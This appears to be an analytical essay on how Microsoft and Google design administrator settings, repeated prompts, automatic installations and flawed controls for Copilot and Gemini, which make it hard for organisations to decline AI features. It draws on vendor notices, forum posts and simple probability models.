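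Professionals can also share and automate the work, so many organisations can use a procedure that one specialist has worked out, with little extra work of their own. Asböck publishes the identifiers that an administrator needs to check licences with a script. A contributor to the Google forum read about the support route and then used it for every customer who had asked to have Gemini turned off.

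Other differences make the task harder for administrators. The doctors' prescription forms and cookie notices appear in front of the person who has to answer them, whereas an administrator has to find the relevant pages and tell several similarly named products apart. Administrators also manage many products besides Copilot, and each vendor changes its settings on its own schedule. The streaming experiment suggests that a clear goal gives only partial protection, though its participants were using an unfamiliar website and lacked an administrator's training.

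The work also takes more time per employee in small organisations. Suppose that reading the instructions, making the changes and testing them takes three hours. That is about half a second per employee in an organisation of 20,000, and nine minutes per employee in a firm of 20. Sunstein argues that sludge most harms people with the least time and attention to spare, and small organisations seem to be in a similar position. Google's missing switch affected customers on its cheaper editions most.

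The number of changes matters even for a competent administrator, because all of them have to be right. Let *p* be the chance of making any one change correctly and *k* the number of changes. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the procedure is

*c* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 0.9, an administrator has a 90% chance of getting a single change right but only a 53% chance of getting all six right. Under the earlier model's assumptions, half of organisations notice a setting and 60% do not want the feature. If the feature is on by default, it then runs in 73% of organisations when switching it off takes one change, and in 84% when it takes six.

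The formula probably exaggerates the problem, since mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Some administrators will get everything right and others will make several mistakes, so more of them would complete all six changes than the formula predicts. But the formula doesn't account for administrators who make five of the six changes and think they have finished. They may be especially likely to think so if the button has disappeared from Outlook and Teams, whereas someone who abandons a cookie notice usually knows they haven't rejected the cookies.

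### When complexity is the price of control

Some of this work exists because administrators want precise controls, and every distinction a vendor supports adds something to the settings page. The firm with 40 paid licences needs a group because it wants to treat two sets of employees differently. A school may want Gemini in Docs but not in Chat, which is possible only if those services have separate switches.

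More options do not necessarily make refusal harder. Nouwens and colleagues found that consent fell by 8 to 20 percentage points when the first page of a notice also let people choose among purposes or companies. People could see these choices alongside the general ones, but could easily miss a "reject all" button on a later page.

One way to tell the two kinds of work apart is to ask whether the vendor could remove a step without taking away a choice. Microsoft could not remove the group from its procedure, because some organisations want to keep Chat for licensed employees only. But it could let one setting control the button in Teams instead of making administrators unpin Chat twice, correct the title of step 1, and display a message that a change will take a day, all without limiting what administrators can choose.

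A single "off everywhere" switch would pass the same test if Microsoft kept the detailed settings. Farronato and colleagues studied a similar arrangement for cookies, in which people choose once in their browser instead of on every website. They estimated that it would be worth $3.70 more per person per week than the best possible notice on each site, mainly because it would save time. Even people whose choices varied from site to site would benefit. Administrators' decisions matter more than cookie choices, so many organisations would still want exceptions, but they could start from "off" and add them.

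The length of Microsoft's procedure may have an innocent explanation. Teams, Edge and Outlook had their own administration tools before Copilot existed, and Microsoft added the assistant to each product. Microsoft shortened the procedure when it reorganised its tools under Unified App Management, which supports this explanation. But Microsoft also made Chat available across the same products without any work by customers. It gave turning Chat on a higher priority than turning it off, and it benefits from the difference whether or not anyone planned it.

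Google's missing switch is harder to explain as a side effect of offering precise control. The switch already existed, a support agent could reveal it in minutes, and hiding it gave customers no additional choice. Google may have treated detailed administration as a feature that Enterprise customers pay for. That is a normal way to price software, but this feature was the ability to decline something Google had added to every plan. The omission also looks less like a mistake than it did in January 2025, when one forum contributor plausibly suggested it was one and the support staff's willingness to fix it seemed to fit. Eighteen months later, Google's documentation still did not list the switch as available to Business customers.

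## Repeated prompts and repeated installation

A vendor can ask again after an administrator has completed every step of an opt-out. Employees see a button, a pinned app or an offer whenever they open a program, and they can accept on any of those occasions. Administrators get a series of notices about new features, each with its own date, and have to act on every one they don't want. Both groups usually need to accept only once, but they may have to refuse each new offer.

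### What repetition does to users

Researchers who study manipulative design use the term "nagging" for offering a feature again after someone has refused or ignored it. The category comes from Gray and colleagues' *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018). *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of shopping websites, summarises it as "repeatedly making the same request to the user". One of Gray and colleagues' examples is an Instagram pop-up about notifications whose only buttons were "OK" and "Not Now", which gave users no way to refuse permanently.

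Nagging might work because more requests catch more people in a receptive mood, or because it wears people down. Voigt and colleagues (2021), in *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping*, suggest that some shoppers get so annoyed by pop-ups that they buy something just to get past them. They built two versions of a fictitious shop. One showed a pop-up on every product page, but it also contained four other manipulative designs, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of nagging. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested nagging separately, using a pop-up that repeatedly asked people, and AI agents working on their behalf, to share their location. Both experiments fit the repetition into a short task, whereas an employee may see the same Copilot button every working day for a year.

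Simple arithmetic shows why a vendor might keep asking. Let *p* be the chance that a person accepts any one prompt. The chance of refusing it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of refusing *n* prompts in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of accepting at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 5%, one prompt persuades 5% of people, 14 are enough to persuade more than half, and 20 persuade 64%.

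The formula unrealistically assumes that everyone is equally persuadable and that earlier prompts do not affect later ones. People who are open to the offer tend to accept early, so later prompts go mostly to more determined refusers. In an extreme case, a tenth of employees accept each prompt half the time and the rest never accept. The first prompt still persuades 5% of employees, but no number of prompts can persuade more than 10%. If the average chance of accepting the first prompt stays the same and each person's chance does not change from prompt to prompt, any variation between people makes the total lower than the formula's figure.

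People also learn to ignore prompts, which psychologists call habituation. The last row of the table assumes that each prompt is a fifth less persuasive than the one before.

| How people respond, if 5% accept the first prompt | Accepted after 5 prompts | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 5% chance every time | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Half have a 1% chance every time, half a 9% chance | 21% | 35% | 52% |
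| One in ten has a 50% chance, the others never accept | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone starts at 5%, and the chance falls by a fifth after each prompt | 16% | 20% | 22% |

At that rate of habituation, the total never gets much above 22%, however often the vendor asks, so the 64% figure is a poor forecast. The total could also exceed 64% if people become more likely to accept over time, because they get worn down or see colleagues using the feature.

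The best evidence on habituation comes from security warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps became much less likely to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested. The decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

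The people in that second experiment had stopped reading, so they let risky apps through. Habituation can therefore increase acceptances as well as reduce them. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to accept when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) raises a similar concern, that too many consent requests may make people indifferent to them.

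The effect of a repeated prompt therefore depends on which response has become automatic. Employees who are used to closing pop-ups will close an offer of an AI assistant, while those who are used to clicking the brightest button may accept it. A toolbar button requires no response, so employees can ignore it indefinitely, but it remains available when they are curious or in a hurry.

If changing a prompt's appearance slows habituation, redesigning a button may slow it too, whether or not the vendor intends it. Windows Latest (2026) reports that Copilot buttons have reappeared in toolbars and sidebars across Office programs after updates. Microsoft also added a floating Copilot button, then began moving Copilot back to the toolbar. An employee who had stopped noticing the old button would have had to get used to it in two new places.

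### What repetition does to administrators

Administrators usually get requests about different features and rarely get the same request twice, so strictly speaking the vendor isn't nagging them. The effect is much the same for an administrator who wants none of the features, because each refusal covers only one feature and they have to refuse again when the next notice arrives.

A UK administrator who wanted as little Copilot as possible has had to deal with at least five dated changes from Microsoft in 21 months, all to one family of products: automatic pinning in May 2025, automatic installation of the Copilot app later that year, Claude in Excel and PowerPoint in May 2026, Claude throughout Copilot on 9 December 2026, and a change to the visibility of paid features at the end of January 2027. The chances of acting in time multiply, as they do across the steps of a long opt-out, so an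 administrator with a 90% chance of catching each change has about a 59% chance of catching all five. That figure treats the changes as independent, but one organisation may catch them all while another, whose administrator has left, misses several in a row.

Professionals also tire of repeated messages. Ancker and colleagues' *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in an electronic record system. The clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, and busier visits may have produced both more reminders and less attention to them.

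Microsoft sends administrators many notices, though they don't interrupt anyone in this way. ChangePilot selected ten Microsoft 365 changes for December 2026 and marked four as needing action. ChangePilot sells a service for tracking such changes, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising the workload, but the dates come from Microsoft. An administrator who spends the week on Claude may have little time left for a spending policy that matters just as much.

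### One installation, six versions of a notice

The Microsoft 365 Copilot app is a Windows program that puts chat, search and agents in one place. As TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will be automatically installed on 365 Clients in October* (2025) points out, it is a renamed version of the Office app. Many computers therefore already had it. In notice MC1152323, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would automatically install the app on other Windows computers with the Microsoft 365 desktop programs, unless an administrator opted out. Microsoft excluded customers in the EEA.

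A public archive of Microsoft's notice records six versions over nine months.

| Date of version | Schedule for automatic installation |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Early October to mid-November 2025 |
| 19 November 2025 | Early December to mid-December 2025 |
| 16 March 2026 | Paused, with no date for resuming |
| 2 June 2026 | Early June to the end of June 2026 |
| 4 June 2026 | Four phases, from 4 June to 1 July 2026 |
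| 15 June 2026 | Mid-June to mid-July 2026 |

The first recorded correction came about six weeks after installation was due to begin. An administrator who checked employees' computers for the app in late October would not have found it, and could easily have concluded that an opt-out had worked or that the computers were not eligible.

Microsoft attributed the March pause to "a technical issue" and did not elaborate. Existing installations stayed in place, so the pause did not help organisations that had already received the app.

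When installation resumed, administrators had little time to react. Microsoft (2026) announced the resumption on 2 June and reported on 4 June that the first phase had started that day. Microsoft promises at least 30 days' notice of major updates that require action, and it had tagged this one as a major change. Customers had known since September that installation would resume at some point, which Microsoft could argue was notice, but they had no date, and many would have stopped checking. The 15 June version of the announcement gives a later start, so Microsoft may have installed the app on few computers in the first two weeks.

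That version mentions that administrators can opt out but no longer explains where to do so, whereas the September text directed them to the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center. In June, the only preparation Microsoft suggested was to tell users about the app beforehand "to avoid surprises and improve adoption".

#### Whether an earlier opt-out still counted

The opt-out is a tick box that allows automatic installation until an administrator clears it. It is in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center, under Customization > Device Configuration > Modern Apps settings. Microsoft warns administrators not to confuse this console with the Microsoft 365 admin center, where most other Copilot settings are.

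Some administrators cleared the box early. In October 2025, Microsoft described the setting on an event page as applying to the whole tenant, and one administrator replied that their organisation had already turned it off until they understood the deployment better. Microsoft does not say in the final version of its notice whether such choices still applied when installation resumed.

Opt-outs made in 2025 most likely carried over. Microsoft's documentation from March describes the same box in the same place as the copy from May, and Windows Latest gives the same route to it after the resumption. Microsoft appears to have kept the setting, so it didn't have to convert administrators' choices the way it did with Claude. It also didn't ask them to opt out again. None of this is a commitment, but an administrator who opted out in 2025 can check that the box is still clear.

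Windows Latest also writes that "this time" Microsoft was at least offering an opt-out, which implies that the option was new, but it had existed since the first announcement. A reader who had already opted out might wrongly conclude that the earlier choice no longer counted.

The pause was riskier for administrators who had not opted out. From March to June they saw no new installations, just as if they had opted out, but the box was still ticked. Any who left it ticked because of the pause would have started getting the app in the summer.

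#### What happens after someone uninstalls it

According to Microsoft's FAQ, the app installs automatically only once on each computer, and an employee who uninstalls it has to take action to get it back. That answer predates the resumption, but Microsoft gave no sign in June that it would try again on computers where someone had removed the app.

However, the limit of one installation applies to each computer separately. If an organisation removed the app from every computer without clearing the box, the app would be installed on their replacements.

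The details of eligibility make the result hard to predict from one test machine:

- The computer needs version 2511 or later of the Microsoft 365 programs, and the app can take up to seven days to appear after that.
- Computers that receive updates through the slower Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel don't get the app automatically.
- The EEA exclusion depends on the tenant. A computer in France gets the app if it belongs to an American customer, but a French customer's computer in the United States does not.
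- The installation covers everyone who uses the computer. If one nurse had installed the app on a shared hospital machine, the automatic installation would give it to the other nurses as well.

At least one user has reported repeated installation. On 30 May 2026, OHPRS Admin wrote on Microsoft's support forum, in *Copilot installing, uninstalling, reinstalling on all workstations daily for weeks*, that Copilot kept appearing and disappearing on every computer in an office. The user said that each round involved about 300 files and that nobody there was knowingly using Copilot. The only reply was an AI-generated guess that the deployment or update process was faulty. Microsoft had paused automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app at the time, and the files were in a folder named simply "Copilot", so this was probably the separate consumer app. A malfunction is more likely than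 a policy of daily reinstallation, which would have produced many more complaints.

### A removal policy with three conditions

The consumer app, called Microsoft Copilot, has its own removal policy. In notice MC1289507 of April 2026, Microsoft introduced a setting named RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp, which uninstalls the app from an organisation's computers. Techzine reports that it works only on the Enterprise, Professional and Education editions of Windows. It applies only where all of these are true:

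- Microsoft 365 Copilot is also installed.
- The user did not install the consumer app.
- Nobody has launched the consumer app in the last 28 days.

Microsoft presents the policy as a way to leave one Copilot app on each computer, which explains the first condition. An organisation that wants neither app can't rely on it. If an administrator has opted out of automatic installation and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app isn't there, the administrator would have to install it before the policy could remove the consumer app.

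The 28-day condition has a reasonable purpose, since removing a program that people use would disrupt their work, but it counts any launch of the app as use. Neowin's *Microsoft's Group Policy to remove Copilot in Windows 11* (2026) notes that opening it by accident from the taskbar is enough to prevent removal. ITPro's *Not keen on Microsoft Copilot?* advises administrators to make sure the app doesn't start automatically when people log in.

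The repetition formula shows how occasional mistakes can work against the administrator here. Suppose an employee has a 2% chance of opening the app by mistake on any working day. The chance of making no such mistake over the 20 working days in four weeks is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. About a third of the computers would therefore fail to qualify, even though nobody wanted the app. In practice, a few people would make most of the mistakes, so more computers would qualify, but someone who regularly clicks the wrong icon might never lose the app.

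Employees can reinstall the app after the policy removes it, as Microsoft states in the notice. Microsoft's announcement of the preview version, quoted by ITPro, specified that the policy would uninstall the app "once". The second condition also prevents the policy from removing a reinstalled copy, because the user installed it. An administrator who wants to keep the app off needs another tool. The reply on the support forum suggests AppLocker, a Windows feature that can block chosen programs.

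Neowin thinks Microsoft set the conditions to keep Copilot on computers for as long as possible. That criticism may be too harsh on the 28-day rule, which protects people who use the app, but it fits the rest of the design better. For a different policy, which removes apps that come with Windows, Microsoft (2025) tells administrators to clear the app from the policy before anyone reinstalls it. But under the Copilot policy, the employee can reinstall the app while the administrator's setting is still on.

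### When the request comes from staff

Vendors can also put pressure on administrators through an organization's employees. If employees can see a feature but can't use it, some will ask for it, and the administrator then has to respond to them as well as to the vendor.

In early 2027, Microsoft plans to extend this to features with usage-based billing, where customers pay for use on top of the licence. According to ChangePilot's summary of notice MC1546354, people with a paid Copilot licence will see three such features, Cowork, Code and Autopilot, from the end of January. Organisations on deferred release get another month. ChangePilot advises administrators to decide how they will handle access requests by the time the features appear.

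Until now, Microsoft has let administrators hide these features. Its June documentation describes a setting that hides them from everyone for whom the organisation hasn't set up billing. Microsoft recommends turning visibility on to "promote adoption and awareness" and leaving it off until billing and governance are ready. Administrators who hid the features should check before the end of January whether the setting will still work.

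Even if employees can see Cowork, an administrator has to turn on billing before they can use it, and can limit spending by person or by group. But if employees can see Cowork before billing is enabled, Microsoft lets them request it from inside the app, and administrators "need to review and approve requests based on policy, cost, and compliance".

Even a small share of interested employees can produce a steady flow of requests. If 200 people at a firm can see Cowork and each has a 1% chance of asking for it in a given month, the administrator can expect two requests a month and has an 87% chance of getting at least one. Turning down one colleague does not stop the next from asking. Approving Cowork for everyone would end the requests, which gives a busy administrator a reason to say yes that is unrelated to the feature's suitability.

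The process can also confuse the people who run it. In August 2026, MikeR1 wrote in *Cannot Access Cowork* that a request for Cowork had shown "Request Sent" for several weeks. MikeR1 was also a global administrator with the power to approve the request, but could not find where to do so.

Microsoft has used the same approach for the paid Copilot licence. In 2026 it added an optional field, on by default, where employees requesting a licence can explain why they need it. It also let administrators write different request policies for different groups. In November it began limiting how much people without the licence can use Copilot Chat. According to *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026), administrators can neither see nor change the limits, and Microsoft advised them to brief their help desks and review their licence request settings.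 Microsoft evidently expected some people who reached a limit to request a licence.

Copilot's model list now works similarly. Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026) reports that it includes models the user can't select. By default, Google also lets employees request licences for an expanded AI package. It emails each request to the organisation's most senior administrators, who can turn requests off.

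Requests can be useful. Administrators learn from them who wants a feature and why, and employees get an alternative to pasting work documents into a personal account. A written justification is a better basis for a decision than a vendor's announcement. The pressure comes from the vendor's control over what employees see. An organisation that had decided against Cowork would have no use for a request button and would probably prefer a page explaining its decision.

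### Rules against asking again

A few laws restrict repeated prompts, but they were written to protect consumers. South Korea's Act on Consumer Protection in Electronic Commerce is among the most direct. Since an amendment took effect in February 2025, it has prohibited businesses from using pop-ups or similar means to ask consumers repeatedly to change a choice they have already made. A business can still ask if it lets the consumer turn off such requests for a minimum period.

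The act does not generally cover purchases that a business makes for commercial purposes, unless the business is effectively in the position of a consumer and buys on the same terms. A shop with five employees that orders a standard software plan online might qualify, but a hospital group with a negotiated contract almost certainly would not. Even for the shop, the rule fits pop-ups better than notices about new features, because a vendor that offers Claude in Excel can argue that it is not asking the customer to reverse a decision about anything else.

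The Digital Services Act, one of two relevant European Union laws, prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces to manipulate people. It allows the European Commission to issue guidance on specific practices, including repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. A business can be a user under this law. But the rule covers platforms that spread information to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so an organisation's private email and documents fall largely outside it.

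Under the Digital Markets Act, if someone refuses to let a gatekeeper (one of the largest technology companies) combine their personal data across certain services, the company may not ask again for the same purpose more than once within a year. This limit applies to consent for particular uses of data and does not stop a company from repeatedly showing an assistant's button or offering a new feature.

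These laws are also written for cases where the person who refuses is the one who gets the next prompt. In a workplace, the administrator refuses, and the vendor then shows the button to employees who have never refused it. For an employee who first sees Cowork in January 2027, the prompt will be a first offer, even if the administrator turned Cowork down months earlier.

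## Where a control does not reach or does not work

Even if an administrator chooses the right setting, saves it and reads every notice, employees may still not get what the administrator chose. They may reach the assistant by a route the setting doesn't cover. Vendors usually document these limits, so an administrator can find them by reading carefully. The setting may also fail on a route it does cover because of a fault in the vendor's software, which an administrator usually needs a test to find.

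### A personal Copilot on company documents

Staff may use Copilot on their employer's files even if the employer has never bought a Copilot licence. Microsoft includes Copilot in its Personal, Family and Premium plans for households. An employee with one of these plans can sign in to Word with both a personal and a work account, open a company document using the work account's permissions, and ask the Copilot from the personal plan to summarise it.

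In notice MC981462, Microsoft told administrators that staff would be able to use a personal Copilot on work files from March 2025, and promised that a policy for blocking this would be available by the end of January. The policy, "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents", is in Cloud Policy, a service for managing the Office programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, leaving the policy unconfigured has the same effect as enabling it, so administrators have to disable it to block the feature. The feature is always off in Microsoft's US government clouds and in the version of Microsoft 365 that the company 21Vianet runs in China. Customers in one of the government clouds can see the policy, but changing it has no effect.

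Copilot can search the organisation's mail and files with a paid work licence but not with a personal plan. *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work* (Baroudi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's own blog, states that Copilot on a personal plan can work only with the open document. But Microsoft's documentation states that it can also draft text from other specific documents that the employee has permission to open. An administrator who had read only the blog post would underestimate how much company material a personal plan can draw on.

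Baroudi calls the arrangement "a safer alternative to other bring-your-own-AI scenarios". The argument is that employees already bring their own AI tools to work, and with a personal Copilot the company's content stays in Microsoft's cloud under the employer's data protection terms. Microsoft does not train its foundation models on that content, the employer's restrictions on web search still apply, and the audit logs can record what the employee did. This is better than pasting a contract into an unknown chatbot. But some employees with a home subscription would not otherwise have used AI on the contract at all, and for them the default adds a use the employer never approved.

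Several administrators objected in the comments under the post. One, TDobson, had "disabled this almost immediately", arguing that staff would feel pressure to spend their own money to keep up with colleagues and that the employer would find it harder to compare people's performance fairly. Another commenter, Matt_BA, welcomed the feature, compared it to buying a better headset than the standard issue, and thought that demonstrations with a personal licence might persuade companies to buy more. A Microsoft employee answered the critics by linking to the policy that turns the feature off. That helps administrators who know about the feature, but the critics wanted it to stay off until an administrator turned it on.

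One of them, wroot, compared it to an earlier dispute about purchases by employees. In October 2019, Microsoft announced that employees would soon be able to buy Power BI, Power Apps and Power Automate, its tools for data analysis, simple apps and automation, without an administrator's approval. At first, administrators had no way to prevent this. After they protested, Microsoft postponed the start from November to January 2020 and added a command for turning purchases off. Purchases remained on by default, and an administrator who objected on principle had to turn them off separately for each product. Microsoft scheduled the off switch for personal Copilot plans to arrive before the feature itself, but again left the feature on by default.

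### One app for home and work

Disabling multiple account access stops employees from using a personal Copilot plan on company files inside Word, but they can still open a personal Copilot separately and paste in the text. Administrators could make this harder by blocking the consumer Copilot's web address, and Microsoft had published instructions for doing so.

That block became less useful in August 2026. In notice MC1454108, Microsoft (2026) announced that one Copilot app would serve both personal and work accounts, and that the work version would move to a new web address. Personal accounts can use the same address, so blocking it would also block the work version. Microsoft said its enterprise controls were unchanged and administrators could still limit personal accounts with "Tenant Restrictions".

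Adam Fowler IT's *Microsoft says use Tenant Restrictions to block personal Copilot access* (2026) describes an administrator's attempt to follow that advice. Tenant Restrictions control which accounts people can sign in to from company devices and networks. They are not specific to Copilot, so blocking personal Microsoft accounts also locks staff out of other services, such as Hotmail. The administrator can't exempt individuals.

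The restriction takes effect only if something enforces it on employees' computers or on the network. The options were a Microsoft network service that takes a large project to introduce, a company proxy server, or a Windows setting still in preview. The administrator tried the Windows setting, and it kept the personal account out of Copilot. But the apps kept prompting for a password and showed generic errors instead of explaining the block, so an employee would probably have reported a broken login. During the set-up, Microsoft's Copilot had recommended an option that did not exist.

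### Switches that cover an app but not its data

Google's switches for Gemini determine where employees can use the assistant, but not what it can read. The secretary in the hypothetical hospital could therefore still use Gemini in Gmail to ask about a letter in Drive. Google warns administrators of this gap on the page that describes the switches.

Turning Gemini off in one service therefore doesn't by itself stop it from reading that service's data. An administrator could turn off five of the six switches and leave Gemini on only in Gmail, where it seems harmless, and employees could still ask it about their files in Drive. To keep Gemini away from those files, the administrator would have to turn it off in every service that can read them or find a control that applies to the data.

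Google announced a control of that kind in *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (22 April 2026). Workspace Intelligence supplies Gemini with information from Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive, and new settings determine which of these sources it may use. Excluding Drive looks much closer to what a hospital with confidential letters would want. But Google's July documentation still contained the warning about other apps and did not mention the new settings, so an administrator should test them on a harmless file before relying on them.

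Microsoft's Researcher and Analyst agents stay available to everyone with a paid Copilot licence even if an administrator has turned agents off, according to its *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025). Microsoft made the change from 15 December 2025, citing customer feedback, and regards the two as part of the basic product. For employees without access to other agents, Researcher and Analyst disappear from the navigation but remain in the chat's tools, so an administrator who checked only the navigation would think the switch had removed them. Administrators can still block each one individually.

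Turning features on or off also does not fix badly set file permissions. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports security experts' concern that, although Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, this can be a great deal. If a list of planned redundancies is in a folder that the whole company can open, switching Copilot off makes the list harder to find by accident, but anyone who finds the folder can still read it.

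### Whether blocking pushes people to worse tools

Baroudi's case for personal Copilot plans is a version of a common objection to strict controls. If an employer blocks a managed assistant, staff may turn to tools the employer can't see, and company data may become less safe.

How far this is true depends on how many people switch and how much riskier the other tools are. Let *d* be the share of Copilot users who move to an unmanaged tool after a block, and *k* the risk of using that tool relative to Copilot. If the others stop using AI and the switchers use it as much as before, the block reduces the total risk only when

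*d* × *k* < 1

If an unmanaged tool is five times as risky as Copilot, blocking Copilot reduces risk if fewer than one in five people switch to that tool. If the tool is 20 times as risky, blocking increases risk once more than one in twenty switch. An employer with very sensitive data therefore can't assume that blocking is the cautious choice.

Nearly half of the employees surveyed for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including putting sensitive company information into free public tools. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm that also sells advice on AI.

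An administrator who blocks Copilot therefore shouldn't expect AI use to stop. But the survey can't be used to estimate *d*, because it didn't cover the same workplaces before and after a block. Some rule-breakers may have had an approved assistant and preferred another one. The answers also depend on people knowing the rules and admitting that they broke them. Employers that introduced a block at different times could provide better evidence by comparing visits to public AI services before and after.

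Employers can reduce the risk by offering an alternative. TDobson preferred that the employer provide Copilot inside the tenant, with equal access and a clear policy. Narrow controls should also divert fewer people to other tools than a complete block. If a rule blocks Copilot only from labelled patient letters, staff can still use it for everything else and have less reason to look for another tool, although someone in a hurry might paste a letter into one.

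The objection gives administrators a reason to consider allowing personal plans. It is a weaker reason to allow them by default in organisations that have not considered the question, because Microsoft doesn't know whether their staff were using anything else.

### The confidential emails

Administrators at some organisations had correctly set data loss prevention rules to keep Copilot from using anything labelled confidential. In early 2026, a fault let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in Outlook's Drafts and Sent Items folders despite these rules. The dates below come from Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) and The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*.

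| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first reported the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issued a service alert, found an error in its code and started to deploy a fix within three hours |
| 10 February | Microsoft was still distributing the fix and expected to finish by 24 February |
| Mid-February | The news site BleepingComputer brought the fault to wider attention |
| 18 February | Microsoft was contacting some of the affected customers |
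| 19 February | Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers |

The fault lasted about four weeks, though finding its cause took only a few hours. Thirteen days passed between the first reports and the alert, and distributing the fix took more than two weeks. The fault may have lasted longer, because The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was when it began or when customers first noticed it. TechInformed says public copies of the incident record don't show how many organisations or emails the fault affected.

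The alert was easy to overlook because Microsoft described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds more like poor summaries than a failed security rule. The administrator who writes for Office 365 for IT Pros had an affected tenant but learned of the fault from a reader's comment, after Microsoft had already fixed it there.

Microsoft said the fault had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot had used emails written by the person using it. That makes a serious leak between colleagues unlikely. The NHS in England posted Microsoft's notice on a support site for its staff. TahawulTech reports that the NHS said the emails remained with their authors and no patient information was exposed.

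But the rule was meant to keep Copilot from processing these messages at all. A law firm that had promised a client that no AI system would handle its correspondence would have broken that promise even if every summary went only to the lawyer who wrote the email. Microsoft also said its "data protection policies remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with its admission that Copilot could return content from emails labelled confidential.

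Office 365 for IT Pros argues that Microsoft should have caught the fault before release, because confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and that folder is easy to test.

### Other controls that failed

According to GitHub's *Copilot Policy Propagation Delays* (2026), a code change on 3 February, the day of Microsoft's alert, increased the number of background tasks needed to pass an enterprise's policy on to its organisations and users. When GitHub released new Copilot models on 5 and 7 February, many enterprises' policies needed updating, and the tasks piled up. Until 10 February, a policy change could take up to 24 hours to apply.

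GitHub lost none of the changes, and most of its updates during the incident were about newly enabled models that failed to appear. But the delay affected every Copilot policy change, so an administrator who disabled a model in an emergency could have waited a day for the change to reach developers. GitHub first reported the problem publicly nearly six days after it began, and has since added an alert that detects such backlogs.

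In 2025 a block on Copilot Chat failed for some US government customers. Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users* (2025) confirms that Chat still appeared in the older version of Outlook after administrators removed users' licences or blocked the app. Microsoft fixed this in July 2025. The administrators' separate restriction on web search kept working throughout.

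Another case has thinner evidence. Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reports that administrators who had selected a policy meant to block agents for everyone found some Copilot agents still available to install. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed this, and some of it could reflect a misunderstanding of what the policy covered.

Faults can also block access that users should have. For almost 11 hours on 16 and 17 January 2026, GitHub mistakenly denied some Copilot Business users access to features and models because their enterprises had not configured the relevant policy (GitHub, 2026). Users saw error messages and complained, and GitHub reversed the update that night.

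The email fault lasted roughly 60 times as long. Two incidents at different companies can't establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason to expect one. People notice at once when they lose a feature, but someone who gets a helpful summary of a confidential email sees no error to report. If that explanation is right, faults that make a control too permissive will tend to last longer than faults that make it too restrictive, even if vendors introduce both kinds equally often and repair them with equal care.

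### Missing records

An administrator who suspects that a control has failed will probably check the audit logs, but these have had faults too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes one that the researcher Zack Korman reported in August 2025. Copilot could sometimes use a file in an answer without the log recording the file's name. Microsoft fixed the fault, and when Office 365 for IT Pros retested it, the log included the file details again.

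Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft also failed to log four kinds of change that administrators and builders made to agents, including changes to how agents were shared and how users signed in. The gap lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft rated the problem as important and fixed it by 5 October. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, later found that logging for two of the four kinds had become unreliable again, and it was still unreliable in March 2026. An administrator who tested the logging in mid-October could have found that it worked, then wrongly relied on it for months.

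On 22 June 2026, Microsoft told administrators that its retention policies, which keep or delete records on a schedule, had not consistently covered Copilot conversations in every app. It had extended them to all supported Copilot apps on 17 June. Until then, an organisation with a correct policy could still have kept some conversations for too long or lost others too early.

These gaps matter most when another control has also failed. A hospital that searched an incomplete log for patient letters might have found none and wrongly concluded that its rule was working.

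### Accidents and commercial decisions

Vendors choose their defaults deliberately, whereas a fault is an accident that the vendor usually wants to correct. GitHub's January mistake kept people from using features that GitHub wanted them to have, so not every failure is a way of increasing use. When a vendor repairs a fault, the administrator's earlier choice normally takes effect again without further work, but an administrator who dislikes a new default has to choose a setting and save it.

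If Copilot summarises a confidential email despite a control meant to prevent it, the administrator has lost control over that email, whether the cause was a sales target or a programming error. If the employer has told a regulator or a client that AI cannot access its data, that statement is inaccurate either way.

A fault can be harder to manage than an unwelcome default. Vendors normally announce a new default in advance, but they can't warn administrators about a fault they haven't found. A settings page usually shows what the administrator selected, so during the email fault it would have shown the rule as switched on.

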